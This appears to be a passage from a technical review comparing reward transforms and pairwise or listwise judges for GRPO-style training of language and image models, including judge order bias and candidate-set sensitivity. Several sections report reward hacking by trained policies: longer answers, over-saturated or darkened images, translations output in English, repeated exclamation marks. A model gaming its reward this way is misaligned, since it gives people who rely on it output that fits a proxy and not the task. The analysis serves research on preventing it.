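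The paper's own method, G3PO, ranks responses by correctness and uses the process reward model's score only to order responses that are equally correct. In one example, a wrong answer has the highest score in a group of six. GOPO gives it an advantage of 2, while G3PO ranks it below the three correct answers and gives it −0.4. G3PO averaged 42.1% accuracy across the benchmarks, compared with 39.5% for GRPO trained on the best weighted sum of the two rewards. Most of the gain over GOPO therefore comes from adding correctness and giving it priority, not from ranking itself.

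Pronesti and colleagues also trained for three times as long to see the effects of exploitation. They compared G3PO with GRPO on the sum of the two rewards.

| Method and training length | Accuracy | Process reward score | Response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, standard | 76.4% | 0.65 | 410 |
| GRPO, three times as long | 74.8% | 0.91 | 981 |
| G3PO, standard | 78.1% | 0.64 | 395 |
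| G3PO, three times as long | 77.6% | 0.77 | 740 |

GRPO and G3PO both led to overoptimization, with higher scores, longer responses and lower accuracy. Accuracy fell less under G3PO, partly because the score rose less. For every 0.1 increase in the score, accuracy fell by 0.6 points under GRPO and 0.4 under G3PO. This difference favours G3PO, but it is small and comes from a single run. The test did not include GOPO, so it provides little evidence about ranking without correct answers.

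G3PO's protection disappears when a group's answers are all right or all wrong, because the process reward model then determines the whole ranking. Groups with only right answers become common as a policy improves. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, 43% of groups of eight contain no wrong answers.

In these experiments, plain ranks failed most clearly on medical questions. GOPO, trained on the process reward model and a formatting reward, produced unparsable or inconclusive outputs on the multiple-choice benchmarks. On a set of open-ended questions, it met only 19.1% of the weighted grading criteria, while GRPO trained on correctness met 45.4%. Pronesti and colleagues did not run GRPO on the process reward model's scores for this task, so the failure may be due more to the reward model than to the ranking.

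These runs also show that the explanation based on step length is incomplete. On mathematics, GOPO ended with a KL divergence of 0.024, compared with 0.018 for GRPO and 0.016 for G3PO. G3PO uses the same evenly spaced advantages as GOPO, so the size of the advantages alone does not determine how far a policy moves. The distance also depends on whether the rewards keep pushing the policy in the same direction.

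### Noisy ratings

Reward errors can be random or systematic, and ranks can limit the damage from random ones. Suppose an error lifts the worst of eight responses to the top of the group. GOPO wrongly gives that response an advantage of 2, but the advantages of the other seven each drop by only 4/7 and keep their order and spacing. With raw scores, a large enough error would squeeze the other seven advantages together.

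In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) measured how much random error a language model introduces when it rates responses from 1 to 10. For each of 1,000 prompts, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters rated the same eight responses 16 times. They measured agreement between the repeated rankings with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). The median was 0.61, well below the 0.9 they consider suitable for stable training. For some responses, the standard deviation of the repeated ratings reached about 4.5 points.

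Some of this disagreement is harmless. All eight responses came from the same policy, and if several were equally good, a rater with small random errors would keep changing their order. Kendall's W does not distinguish these changes from a failure to recognize a clearly better response.

ODRPO (Ordinal Decomposition for Robust Policy Optimization) keeps more information than a rank transform. It treats a rating as a series of pass-or-fail tests: is it at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 10? It standardizes the results of each test within the group and adds them up. In the main experiments, the test at threshold k also gets a weight of

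√k · (0.1 + 4μ(1 − μ)),

where μ is the share of the group that passes. This Gini weight is largest when about half the group passes, apart from the factor √k, which favours higher thresholds. A second version gives less weight to thresholds below the group's median.

A response with an extreme rating can still dominate its group. Ratings of 6, 6, 7 and 10 give GRPO advantages of −0.76, −0.76, −0.15 and 1.68. ODRPO with Gini weights, rescaled to the same size, gives −0.76, −0.76, −0.16 and 1.68. Only the response rated 10 passes the top three thresholds, so the size of its lead still affects its advantage.

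The larger difference between ODRPO and GRPO may be in how they size updates across prompts. Patel and colleagues rescale ODRPO's advantages across the batch instead of within each group, so prompts whose ratings are spread over many thresholds get larger updates than prompts whose ratings differ by a point. In GRPO, the updates for both kinds of prompt are the same size.

Patel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback prompts and tested them on three benchmarks. When built on GRPO, ODRPO raised the average score by 1.2% to 2.5% in relative terms. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B won 56.9% of comparisons with its starting policy after GRPO, 57.1% and 58.1% after the two weighted versions of ODRPO, and 59.3% after ODRPO without weights. A win rate on this benchmark's 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the weighted versions' gains over GRPO could easily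 be chance.

The gains were larger with MaxRL, an alternative to GRPO that divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. ODRPO's largest reported improvement was on a test of factual grounding, where the score rose from 14.2% to 16.3%, a relative gain of 14.8%.

Another experiment helps separate noise reduction from other benefits. Patel and colleagues collected up to 32 ratings for each response and trained on the most common one. With a single rating, the median-weighted version of ODRPO scored 57.2% on AlpacaEval and MaxRL scored 53.2%. With 32 ratings, ODRPO scored 59.8%, while MaxRL stayed below its best result of 54.6%. ODRPO's lead grew from 4 points to more than 5, even though voting had removed much of the random noise. The lead should have shrunk if ODRPO helped mainly by suppressing that noise, so something else probably accounts for much of the benefit.

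Patel and colleagues also prove that, with three or more rating levels, ODRPO follows the gradient of a fixed objective and GRPO does not. They acknowledge that their median weights and batch rescaling break this property.

The ODRPO paper includes no test for exploitation of the rater. The final rating during training was higher with ODRPO, and the benchmark scores come from the end of one epoch. The rater's instructions were to give the lowest rating to responses that gamed the evaluation through verbosity, flattery or hollow formatting, but the paper does not measure how well this worked.

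### Consistent bias

Averaging and voting remove random errors, but they strengthen a consistent preference. Suppose a judge prefers the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time. A majority of nine independent verdicts favours the longer one 73% of the time, and a majority of 33 does so about 88% of the time. Ranking then places the longer response higher each time it wins. Patel and colleagues list a rater's length bias among the sources of noise, but repeated ratings would not remove it.

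Wang and colleagues use such votes in Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC). Their reward model writes its reasoning about a pair of responses and then names the better one. A common way to score a response with such a model is to use the probability it assigns to the response being better than a single reference. However, once the model has written its reasoning, this probability is often close to 0 or 1. For a related model that rated responses one at a time, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

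RRC counts wins instead. One version compares the eight responses in a group with one another. When the verdicts form a cycle, it settles the pairs with the clearest majorities first and overrides verdicts that conflict with them. The other version compares each response with eight fixed responses from a reference policy, called anchors. This resembles PAR with several references, except that each comparison counts as a full win or loss. Because the anchors don't improve with the policy, the average reward can rise during training. Once every response in a group beats all eight anchors, the responses tie and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

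Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO and used GPT-5 to judge the results. The table shows runs with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and a policy that reasons before it answers. The scores are percentages, and MMLU-Redux tests general knowledge.

| Training | AlpacaEval2 | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 27.4 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
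| Probability of beating one reference | 35.8 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

Training on either kind of score reduced general knowledge by 3 to 4 points, while training on win counts left it roughly unchanged. This is indirect evidence that win counts did less harm to abilities that were not being trained.

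Extra computation does not fully explain the gains. With a 3-billion-parameter reward model, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many judge calls as RRC. It scored 32.8% on AlpacaEval2 with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, while RRC, which counts wins within the group, scored 36.4%. But the extra calls repeated the comparison with one reference, while RRC compared each response with seven or eight different ones. Averaging the probabilities of beating those same responses would show whether the benefit comes from counting wins or from comparing against more responses.

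The results cannot show whether RRC prevents exploitation. Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and reported the one that GPT-4o scored highest on 500 validation examples, so a later collapse would not appear in the table.

Wang and colleagues' procedure does remove one consistent bias. Judges often favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so the procedure assigns the two positions at random. Across many comparisons, the preference for a position then acts as random noise. Random assignment does not do the same for a length preference, because a response is equally long in either position.

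## Training experiments with pairwise judges

A rank transform preserves the order of the reward model's scores, but a pairwise judge can change it, because the judge compares two responses directly and may detect differences that separate scores miss. Replacing raw scores with a judge's verdicts therefore changes both the transform and the source of the judgements, and an experiment that makes both changes at once cannot show which one helped.

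### From verdicts to advantages

Training with a pairwise judge differs from ordinary GRPO only in how it computes rewards. The judge compares every pair of responses in the group, and each response's win rate is its reward. The trainer then standardizes the rewards and updates the policy as usual.

Suppose a judge compares four responses. A beats the other three, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats B. A has a win rate of 1 and the others have win rates of 1/3, so the advantages, computed with the population standard deviation, are 1.73 for A and −0.58 for each of the others. Because the judge's verdicts on B, C and D form a cycle, the update treats the three as equal.

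*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares every pair of responses in both orders to reduce the judge's position bias, then averages each response's results. This takes 56 judge calls for a group of eight. Another version picks one response at random as a pivot and compares the others only with it, which takes 14 calls. The rewards depend heavily on which response is the pivot. If the judge's verdicts are just wins and losses, nearly every response beats a weak pivot, and all those that do get the same score.

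### Pref-GRPO on image generation

*Pref-GRPO*, first posted in August 2025, applies this procedure to FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. Wang, Li and colleagues trained it on 5,000 prompts with groups of eight images. The judge was UnifiedReward-Think, which reasons about two images before choosing one. For comparison, they trained the same generator with reward models that score one image at a time.

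The image model visibly exploited both main scorers. With HPSv2, the score kept rising while the images became over-saturated, and their quality collapsed around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images gradually turned unnaturally dark. Adding scores from CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, made the HPSv2 images less saturated but did not fix them. Example images from the run with the pairwise judge show neither fault.

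Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that HPSv2 failed sooner because its scores within a group are closer together. Standardization removes this difference in spread, so closer scores would matter only if noise made up more of the remaining variation. The two reward models may instead have different flaws, with HPSv2's being easier to exploit.

The table includes an extra run that used UnifiedReward's scores to compute win rates. UniGenBench and GenEval test whether images match their prompts. PickScore, ImageReward and Aesthetic are models of image quality that none of the runs used in training.

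| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 | 3.04 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 | 3.09 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores | 61.81 | 64.85 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 | 3.08 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 | 3.14 |
| UnifiedReward win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 | 3.20 |
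| Pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 | 3.26 |

The pairwise judge gave the best result on every metric, but the three independent quality metrics are poor at detecting exploitation. The HPSv2 run scored above the untrained generator on all three, even though its images became over-saturated, and so did the UnifiedReward run, whose images were dark. Either the metrics miss the same flaws as the reward models, or the scored checkpoints come from before the images were at their worst.

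UniGenBench detected some harm from HPSv2 but did not detect the darkening under UnifiedReward. The benchmark has 600 prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checks each image against one to five specific requirements. In 400 test cases, Gemini's verdicts matched the majority of five human annotators 83% of the time. The style score fell from 83.9 to 75.2 under HPSv2 and rose to 86.1 under UnifiedReward.

Training with the pairwise judge gave its largest gains over training with raw UnifiedReward scores in text rendering, from 34.4 to 47.1, and logical reasoning, from 32.1 to 44.1. The judge reasons before answering, which should help it check whether a sign in an image has the right words, so some of the gain may come from the reasoning rather than the comparison. Training on single-image scores from UnifiedReward-Think would help separate the two effects.

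### The same scores as win rates

The run on UnifiedReward win rates is the most informative part of the paper because it keeps the scorer fixed. It also tests ranking more cleanly than the comparison of GOPO with GRPO, since both UnifiedReward runs standardize their rewards and so have advantages of the same average size.

Changing scores to win rates raised the UniGenBench score by 0.70 points, and switching to the pairwise judge raised it by a further 5.14. The transform accounts for 12% of the total improvement over raw scores on UniGenBench, 26% on GenEval, and about a fifth on the three independent quality metrics.

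Even the gain of 0.70 is uncertain. Wang, Li and colleagues report a score of 61.30 for the untrained generator in one comparison and 60.97 in another, so repeating the evaluation may change a result by 0.3. Repeating the training would add more variation. All the metrics improved, which suggests a small real benefit, although image-quality metrics tend to be correlated.

Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that the relative objective is the key stabilizing factor and that a dedicated judge strengthens it further. The benchmark scores don't measure stability, so the evidence consists of example images, which darken much less in the run on win rates than in the run on raw scores. The difference may be real, but a few examples cannot show how common the difference was or whether the darkening had only been delayed. Plotting average brightness on a fixed set of prompts throughout training, for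 several runs, would have answered both questions without a judge.

The proxy reward, UnifiedReward's score, rose more with win rates (0.16) than with raw scores (0.10). The images from the policy trained on win rates were less dark, so they should have scored lower if darkening were the main way to raise this score. That policy must have raised it in other ways, some of which may be real improvements. The policy trained with the pairwise judge scored even higher, at 3.26, although it was not trained on UnifiedReward's scores.

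However, for every 0.1 increase in the proxy reward (the UnifiedReward score), the UniGenBench score rose by roughly 1.9 points with win rates and 2.3 with raw scores. Diminishing returns could explain the smaller gain, because training on win rates raised the UnifiedReward score more. Comparing checkpoints with the same UnifiedReward score would show whether win rates changed what the policy learned or only how much that score rose.

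Calculating win rates from existing scores takes almost no compute, and Wang, Li and colleagues recommend it to developers who have only a scalar reward model. This is reasonable for image generation, as long as the developer does not expect it to provide most of the benefit of a new judge.

They also added a raw CLIP score to the pairwise reward. UniGenBench rose to 70.02 and GenEval to 71.26, while all four quality scores fell slightly. They saw no obvious exploitation in the images. Since CLIP and the judge reward different things, this result is weak evidence that win rates would stabilize training on a scorer that the policy can easily exploit.

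### Random flips and consistent bias

To test robustness, Wang, Li and colleagues reversed each of the judge's verdicts with a probability of 10%. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, losing about a fifth of the total gain from training with the judge, and GenEval fell from 70.53 to 70.12. The run still did better than every run trained on scalar scores.

Random flips leave the direction of training unchanged on average. If an image would normally win a share w of its comparisons, its expected win rate after the flips is

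0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.8w.

All the win rates move toward one half, but their expected order stays the same, and standardization restores most of the spread.

A consistent bias does change the direction. Suppose a group contains four dark and four light images of equal quality. The judge picks winners at random, except that it changes 10% of the verdicts between dark and light images, always in favour of the dark one. Dark images then win 60% of those comparisons. Their expected win rate is 0.56, against 0.44 for light images, and after standardization the average advantages are roughly +0.3 and −0.3. This pushes the policy toward dark images on every prompt. The robustness test also changed 10% of verdicts, but here the policy can exploit the changes by producing darker images.

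Wang, Li and colleagues chose 10% because it roughly matches how often people disagree about images. Some of that disagreement may be systematic, for instance if some people reliably prefer brighter colours, and independent flips leave that out too.

### The cost of comparing every pair

The number of pairs grows with the square of the group size. Wang, Li and colleagues timed the reward computation with four groups per training step, using four H800 GPUs for the judge and four more for training.

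| Images per group | Calls per step, single scores | Time | Calls per step, pairwise | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 3 s | 112 | 7 s |
| 12 | not reported | not reported | 264 | 14 s |
| 16 | 64 | 5 s | 480 | 22 s |

At 16 images, the pairwise judge makes 7.5 times as many calls as the scalar model but takes only 4.4 times as long, because the server handles many calls in parallel. (The paper reports a 3.1-times slowdown, which is the ratio of 22 seconds to 7.) The call counts show that the judge saw each pair in only one order. Showing both orders would double the calls.

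An extra four seconds per step is acceptable for groups of eight, but groups of 64, as in *DeepSeekMath*, would be much harder to use. Four such groups contain 8,064 pairs. At the speed measured for 16 images, judging them would take about six minutes per step, compared with about 20 seconds for scoring the images individually.

With a fixed set of anchors, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to group size. Wang, Zhu and colleagues used fixed anchors in RRC and found that a small number was enough for strong performance. Anchors don't necessarily reduce the number of comparisons in small groups. With eight responses, eight anchors require 64 comparisons, while comparing every pair of responses requires 28. With 64 responses, eight anchors require 512 comparisons instead of 2,016.

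Some developers use comparisons only to train the reward model. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on visual generation, adds pairwise preferences to the training of its reward model but scores outputs one at a time while training the policy, which makes larger groups practical. *IRPM* (2026) also aims to avoid the computation that pairwise judges require during policy training. It trains a judge of single responses by sampling several evaluations of a chosen response and several of a rejected one, then comparing the two sets. Both methods produce ordinary scores, which the trainer can still convert to ranks.

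### Ranking several responses at once

A judge can also evaluate several responses in one call. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a Ranking Reward Model that takes four responses and outputs their order. When there is no answer key, the paper's method, Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), gives evenly spaced rewards from 1 for the top rank to 0 for the bottom. Training for 100 steps took 79.1 GPU hours with RLRR and 85.5 with a scalar reward model that evaluated each response separately.

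RLRR splits a group of eight into two sets of four, and the model never compares responses across the sets. The two best responses fall into different sets 57% of the time. Each then ranks first in its own set, even if one is clearly better.

Niu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended writing with two existing reward models, using either their raw scores or ranks derived from them. They also trained the model with the Ranking Reward Model, which changes both the judge and the transform. The table gives scores on WritingBench, where supervised fine-tuning alone reached 70.90.

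| Existing reward model | Raw scores | Same scores as ranks | Ranking Reward Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 72.88 | 73.64 | 81.33 |
| URM | 73.12 | 74.71 | 81.33 |

Ranks helped a little with both scorers, by 0.76 and 1.59 points, and the new judge added at least 6.6 more, the same pattern as in the image experiment. A single critic model gave all of these scores, so they don't show how much of the gain people would notice. They also don't show whether quality peaked and then declined.

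For mathematics, RLRR adds a rank bonus of at most 0.1 to the reward for a correct answer. This lets the policy learn from groups in which all the answers are right or all are wrong. Such groups give GRPO no signal, and late in training they made up more than 60% of all groups. The bonus is 0.1 × tanh(G/rank − 1), where G is the group size. In a group of eight, it is 0.1000 for the first rank, 0.0995 for the second, 0.076 for the fourth and zero for the last.

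In a control run, Niu and colleagues ranked correct answers above wrong ones but otherwise ordered them randomly. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 36.3% with GRPO, 37.5% with the random order and 38.0% with the Ranking Reward Model. The random order therefore achieved about 70% of the improvement over GRPO without any judgement of quality beyond correctness.

A safeguard in RLRR may explain why a random order helped. It prevents a correct answer's advantage from falling below −0.001 and a wrong answer's from rising above 0.001. If all eight answers are correct, some receive a positive advantage and none receives a meaningful negative one, so training reinforces correct answers. If all are wrong, training discourages them. This signal comes from correctness, and the ranking only determines how it is divided among the answers. Larger groups are less often all correct or all wrong, so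 this explanation also fits RLRR's one-point lead over GRPO with groups of eight and their tie at 55.4% with groups of 16.

### Translation and off-target output

In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that reads up to four translations of a sentence together. It writes an analysis, ranks the translations and gives each a score consistent with the ranking. The trainer uses these scores directly as rewards, so the experiment changes the judge without adding a separate rank or win-rate transform. The policy's training largely used the same settings as the judge's, which omitted the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation.

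Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at telling translations apart when it scored them separately. It gave the maximum score to between 28% and 64% of translations, depending on the dataset, when it scored them one at a time, and to between 22% and 40% when it saw them together. On a set of difficult Chinese–English examples, it ranked a human translation above a model's 51% of the time with separate scores and 89% with joint scores. The test counts a tie as an error, so some of the failures with separate scores are ties rather than wrong preferences. Under GRPO, a tie gives the policy no information about which of the two translations is better, but it doesn't push the policy in the wrong direction.

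The next table shows quality scores from gpt-oss-120b, a separate language model. The last column is for a policy that translates without reasoning first. "Seven languages" means translation from English into seven European languages.

| Training reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | Seven languages | Seven languages, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned policy) | 85.50 | 76.80 | 65.71 | 75.33 |
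| BLEURT | 88.21 | 85.52 | 82.00 | 77.49 |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 88.86 | 76.99 | 64.93 | 78.21 |
| Judge of single translations | 89.01 | 45.54 | 8.15 | 7.13 |
| GRRM | 89.85 | 87.91 | 83.86 | 78.88 |

When the judge scored translations one at a time, the policy learned to answer in English even if the prompt asked for another language. Its reward rose almost to the maximum early in training. Translation into English still improved, so tests of that direction alone would not have revealed the failure. The reasoning policy made similar errors when trained with the Bradley–Terry reward model, but less often.

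Factors other than joint judging could also have prevented this. BLEURT scores each translation separately against a human reference, and the policy trained on it stayed in the right language. When the policy did not reason, training with the Bradley–Terry model also came within a point of training with GRRM on the seven languages. That policy had first been fine-tuned on many languages, while the reasoning policy had been fine-tuned only on Chinese and English, so the starting policy may have mattered as much as the judge. The judge of single translations was also trained on Gemini's separate scores, which were less accurate than the joint scores used to train GRRM.

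Yang, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that relative scoring can give the best translation in a group a high score even when all of them are poor. For example, if the prompt asks for German, an English answer stands out beside a German one, but if the whole group is in English, a relative judge may reward the best English sentence.

### Scoring a group in one pass

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, also changed the judge and kept GRPO's treatment of the scores. Their reward model for questions about images and videos takes all the responses in one sequence and outputs a score for each. With four responses to a video question, this took about a quarter of the computation of scoring them separately. Each score can depend on earlier responses but not later ones, so the model scores the first response without comparing it to the others. Shuffling the responses during the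 reward model's training makes the model less likely to favour a position.

They used this model to train Molmo2-4B, a vision-language model, with groups of four. They then did four runs with a reward model that scores each response separately. In the table, "LoRA" means that training changed only small matrices added to the language model, instead of all its weights. The rank of these matrices sets their size.

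| Reward model | Weights trained | Learning rate | KL weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | All | 0.00001 | 0.05 | WildVision win rate rose from 54.6% to 60.2% |
| Separate | LoRA, rank 32 | 0.000005 | 0.02 | WildVision win rate rose to 55.8% |
| Separate | LoRA, rank 64 | 0.000005 | 0.02 | Policy repeated exclamation marks on every input |
| Separate | All | 0.000005 | 0.02 | Hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1% |
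| Separate | All | 0.000001 | 0.5 | WildVision win rate fell to 53.4% |

Two of the four runs with separate scores ended in exploitation. Yang, Ma and colleagues attribute this to the instability of absolute rewards and write that the joint model avoids it entirely. But none of the four runs used the joint run's learning rate or KL weight. The two exploited runs had a KL penalty less than half as strong as the joint run's, but also a lower learning rate, which should have made collapse less likely, so the settings don't all favour the joint model. There was also only one joint run, and a single success would be no surprise even if half of such runs failed.

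The joint model was also much more accurate. When Yang, Ma and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from Molmo2-4B on the same 73,000 examples, the joint model averaged 64.8% accuracy on six benchmarks and the separate one 54.0%. Starting from Qwen3-VL-4B, the averages were much closer, at 65.1% and 63.0%. Repeating the policy training with the Qwen reward models would show whether joint scoring prevents exploitation when the two judges are almost equally accurate.

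Showing a judge all the responses at once can raise or lower its accuracy. R1-Reward, an existing judge, picked the best of four responses to image questions 58.8% of the time when it compared them in pairs, but only 40.0% when it saw all four together. Qwen3-VL-32B improved from 60.8% in pairs to 67.5% with all four together. A developer who wants to save computation by avoiding pairwise comparison therefore needs to test the chosen judge in the format that training will use.

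The joint model's average reward on validation prompts rose steadily during training, while the separate model's stayed flat. Yang, Ma and colleagues present this as further evidence of stability. But the joint model's training loss, like the Bradley–Terry loss, does not fix the overall level of each group's scores, so a rising average does not by itself show that the responses are getting better.

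## Measurements of what sways a judge that compares group members

When a judge scores responses one at a time, a response gets the same score whatever else is in its group. A judge that compares responses may favour whichever comes first, and a third response may change which of two others it prefers. Its verdicts may also form cycles, where it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Any of these errors can change a response's advantage even though the response itself is the same.

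### Order of presentation

Swapping the order of two responses cannot change which is better, so a judge that changes its verdict after a swap must be wrong at least once. Researchers can therefore measure order bias without an answer key. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, asked four language models to choose between summaries of 200 news articles, all with the same length budget. Swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

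The direction of the bias depended largely on the layout. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came first and the second when the article came last. A correction measured with one prompt may therefore fail with another. In a further test where the judges assessed each criterion separately, letting them answer "equal" and adding a reflection step reduced order disagreements by 44% to 65%.

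*BayesJudge* (2026) found that order bias differed widely between judges on another set of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-biased results and chose the second position in 87% of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 142, of which 48% favoured the second position and 27% the first.

Scoring responses separately does not remove every order effect. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that judges prefer score options in certain positions in a rubric's list, and that the order of the criteria also shifts the scores. But if the rubric stays fixed, any shift that is equal for the whole group cancels in GRPO.

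### The other candidates on show

*One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, by Chang, Cheng and colleagues, contains the most detailed audit of comparative judging. In one example, the judge Qwen3-VL-32B was given three images for a prompt and picked image A. The researchers then added a fourth image, made for a different prompt, that the judge rated 1.1 out of 10 when scoring it alone. With this image in the group, the judge picked image B.

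Chang and colleagues call this candidate-set sensitivity, and they measured it in five open-weight judges using 300 prompts. For each prompt, they showed the judge the three images that people had ranked highest, plus one worse image. An image counted as worse only if the judge rated it at least a point below the top two and preferred both of those to it in either presentation order. They tried up to fifty worse images, one at a time, and recorded whether the winner stayed the same. As a control, they repeated the test with up to fifty near-identical copies of one worse image.

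With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the winner varied for 40% of prompts when the worse images differed and for 9% when they were copies. This difference ranged from 22 to 31 percentage points across the five judges. The judge almost never picked the added image. A similar test with text answers gave a difference of 36 points, although only with Qwen3-VL-8B.

These figures come from a search over fifty images, so they overstate the effect of any one image. Adding one worse image changed Qwen3-VL-8B's choice among the original three in 27% of cases, compared with 26% for a near-identical copy of a fixed worse image and 22% for a plain grey one, so almost any extra image can change a close decision. When the three original images differed more in quality, the difference for Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 22 points to 9.

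Close decisions are common in GRPO because all the responses in a group come from the same policy. Chang and colleagues therefore tested 128 groups of eight images from one generator. When Qwen3-VL-8B judged the whole group at once (listwise judging), reordering the images changed the top pick in 62.5% of groups and flipped the sign of at least one advantage in 89%. The judge was biased towards the end of the list, choosing the last image 32% of the time and the second image 3%.

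In 119 of these groups, the researchers also replaced the eighth image with others that lost to all seven remaining images. The judge's choice among those seven depended on the replacement in 44% of groups, compared with 26% when the replacements were near-identical copies.

It is unclear how far these results apply to closed models. The images that most disrupted Qwen3-VL-8B changed Claude Opus 5.5's choice for 16% of prompts, but repeating the same question changed it for 18%. The test could not have detected a small effect against that much variation.

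### How Swap-Pair works

Chang and colleagues propose Swap-Pair, which shows the judge only two images at a time. It computes the reward in four steps.

1. Ask the judge about each pair twice, once in each order.
2. For each answer, take the log-odds that the judge gives to image x, which is the logarithm of x's probability of winning divided by its probability of losing.
3. Add the two log-odds. If the sum is positive, x wins the pair.
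4. Give each image one point per win and half a point per tie, then divide by the number of opponents.

The points in step 4 are a Copeland score, and dividing them by the number of opponents gives the within-group win rate. Swap-Pair's reward is therefore an ordinary win rate computed from better verdicts, and GRPO standardizes it as usual.

Suppose a judge favours A over B by 0.4 in log-odds but adds 1.0 for whichever image comes first. With A first, the log-odds for A are 1.4, which gives A an 80% chance of winning. With B first, they are −0.6, which gives A a 35% chance. If a trainer asks only once, the winner depends on the order, and asking once in each order and counting votes produces a tie. Swap-Pair adds 1.4 and −0.6 to get 0.8, so A wins. The first-position bonus cancels exactly only because it is the same size in both orders.

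A judge's preference often changes when the order of a pair is swapped. In one test on images that people had ranked highly, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the first image in both orders for 45% of pairs.

Swap-Pair does not prevent cycles. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each image wins one of its two comparisons, so all three have a win rate of 1/2 and an advantage of zero. If a fourth image, D, then joins the group and beats C but loses to A and B, the win rates become 2/3 for A and B and 1/3 for C and D. With the population standard deviation, the advantages are +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D. Adding D gives the group a full-sized training signal where it had none, although the original verdicts stay the same.

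When selecting one image instead of training a policy, Swap-Pair adds a cover rule. One image covers another if it beats that image and everything that image beats. In the example, B covers D because B beats both D and C, the only image D beats. Swap-Pair removes covered images, counts wins among the rest and breaks ties by summing the log-odds margins. The totals are −2.5 for A, 2.5 for B and 0 for C, so B is selected with or without D. Without the cover rule, adding D would change the selection to A, because A and B would tie on wins and A beats B.

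The cover rule is not part of the training reward, so it cannot explain any training result. Cycles seem to be uncommon. One image beat all seven others in all but 4.3% of one set of 256 groups and all but 7.0% of the 128 audit groups. Zarei and colleagues found cycles in at most 1.7% of the sets of three summaries that a judge had ranked consistently in both orders, but in some settings fewer than a fifth of the sets met that condition.

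The next table compares ways of questioning Qwen3-VL-8B. The last column comes from a separate test in which each method chose one of nine images that people had rated. It gives the improvement over a random choice as a share of the largest possible improvement.

| Method | Judge calls for eight images | Top pick changed by reordering | Share of possible gain in human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating each image alone | 8 | 0% | 31.0% |
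| Listwise | 1 | 62.5% | 27.6% |
| Listwise, averaged over eight orders | 8 | 25.0% | 33.8% |
| Pairs, one order | 28 | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Pairs, votes from both orders | 56 | 15.6% | 35.1% |
| Swap-Pair | 56 | 0% | 38.0% |

Comparing images in only one order was no better than rating them separately. Correcting for order made comparison the better method, but even Swap-Pair achieved well under half of the possible gain.

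### Training on one judge's answers

Chang and colleagues then used each method as a GRPO reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, with groups of eight. They ran each method with 16 different random seeds. After 200 steps, they generated one image for each of 1,200 prompts and compared it with the starting model's image. The win rate is the share of prompts on which HPSv2.1 gave the trained model's image a higher score. HPSv2.1 is itself a learned model of human preferences, so it can share errors with the judge.

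| Reward | Win rate, 200 steps | Win rate, 600 steps | Swap-Pair's lead at 200 steps (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating each image alone | 56.2% | not run | 10.2 (6.2 to 14.2) |
| Listwise | 55.0% | 58.6% | 11.4 (7.3 to 15.5) |
| Listwise, averaged | 62.1% | 67.2% | 4.6 (1.6 to 7.7) |
| Tournament | 60.4% | not run | 6.0 (2.1 to 9.9) |
| Pairs, one order | 62.6% | 68.1% | 3.4 (0.5 to 6.4) |
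| Pairs, votes from both orders | 63.2% | 69.9% | 2.6 (−0.4 to 5.6) |
| Swap-Pair | 66.4% | 74.3% | – |

The leads over averaged listwise judging and the two other pairwise methods include data from eight more seeds, so they differ slightly from the gaps between the 200-step win rates. The 600-step results come from those eight seeds.

The judge was the same in every run, so the way the trainer questions it clearly matters. The evidence that adding log-odds works better than counting votes is weaker, because the interval for that comparison includes zero. Swap-Pair was also only 2.2 points ahead of Pref-GRPO's released reward when both used Pref-GRPO's own judge (interval −3.5 to 7.9).

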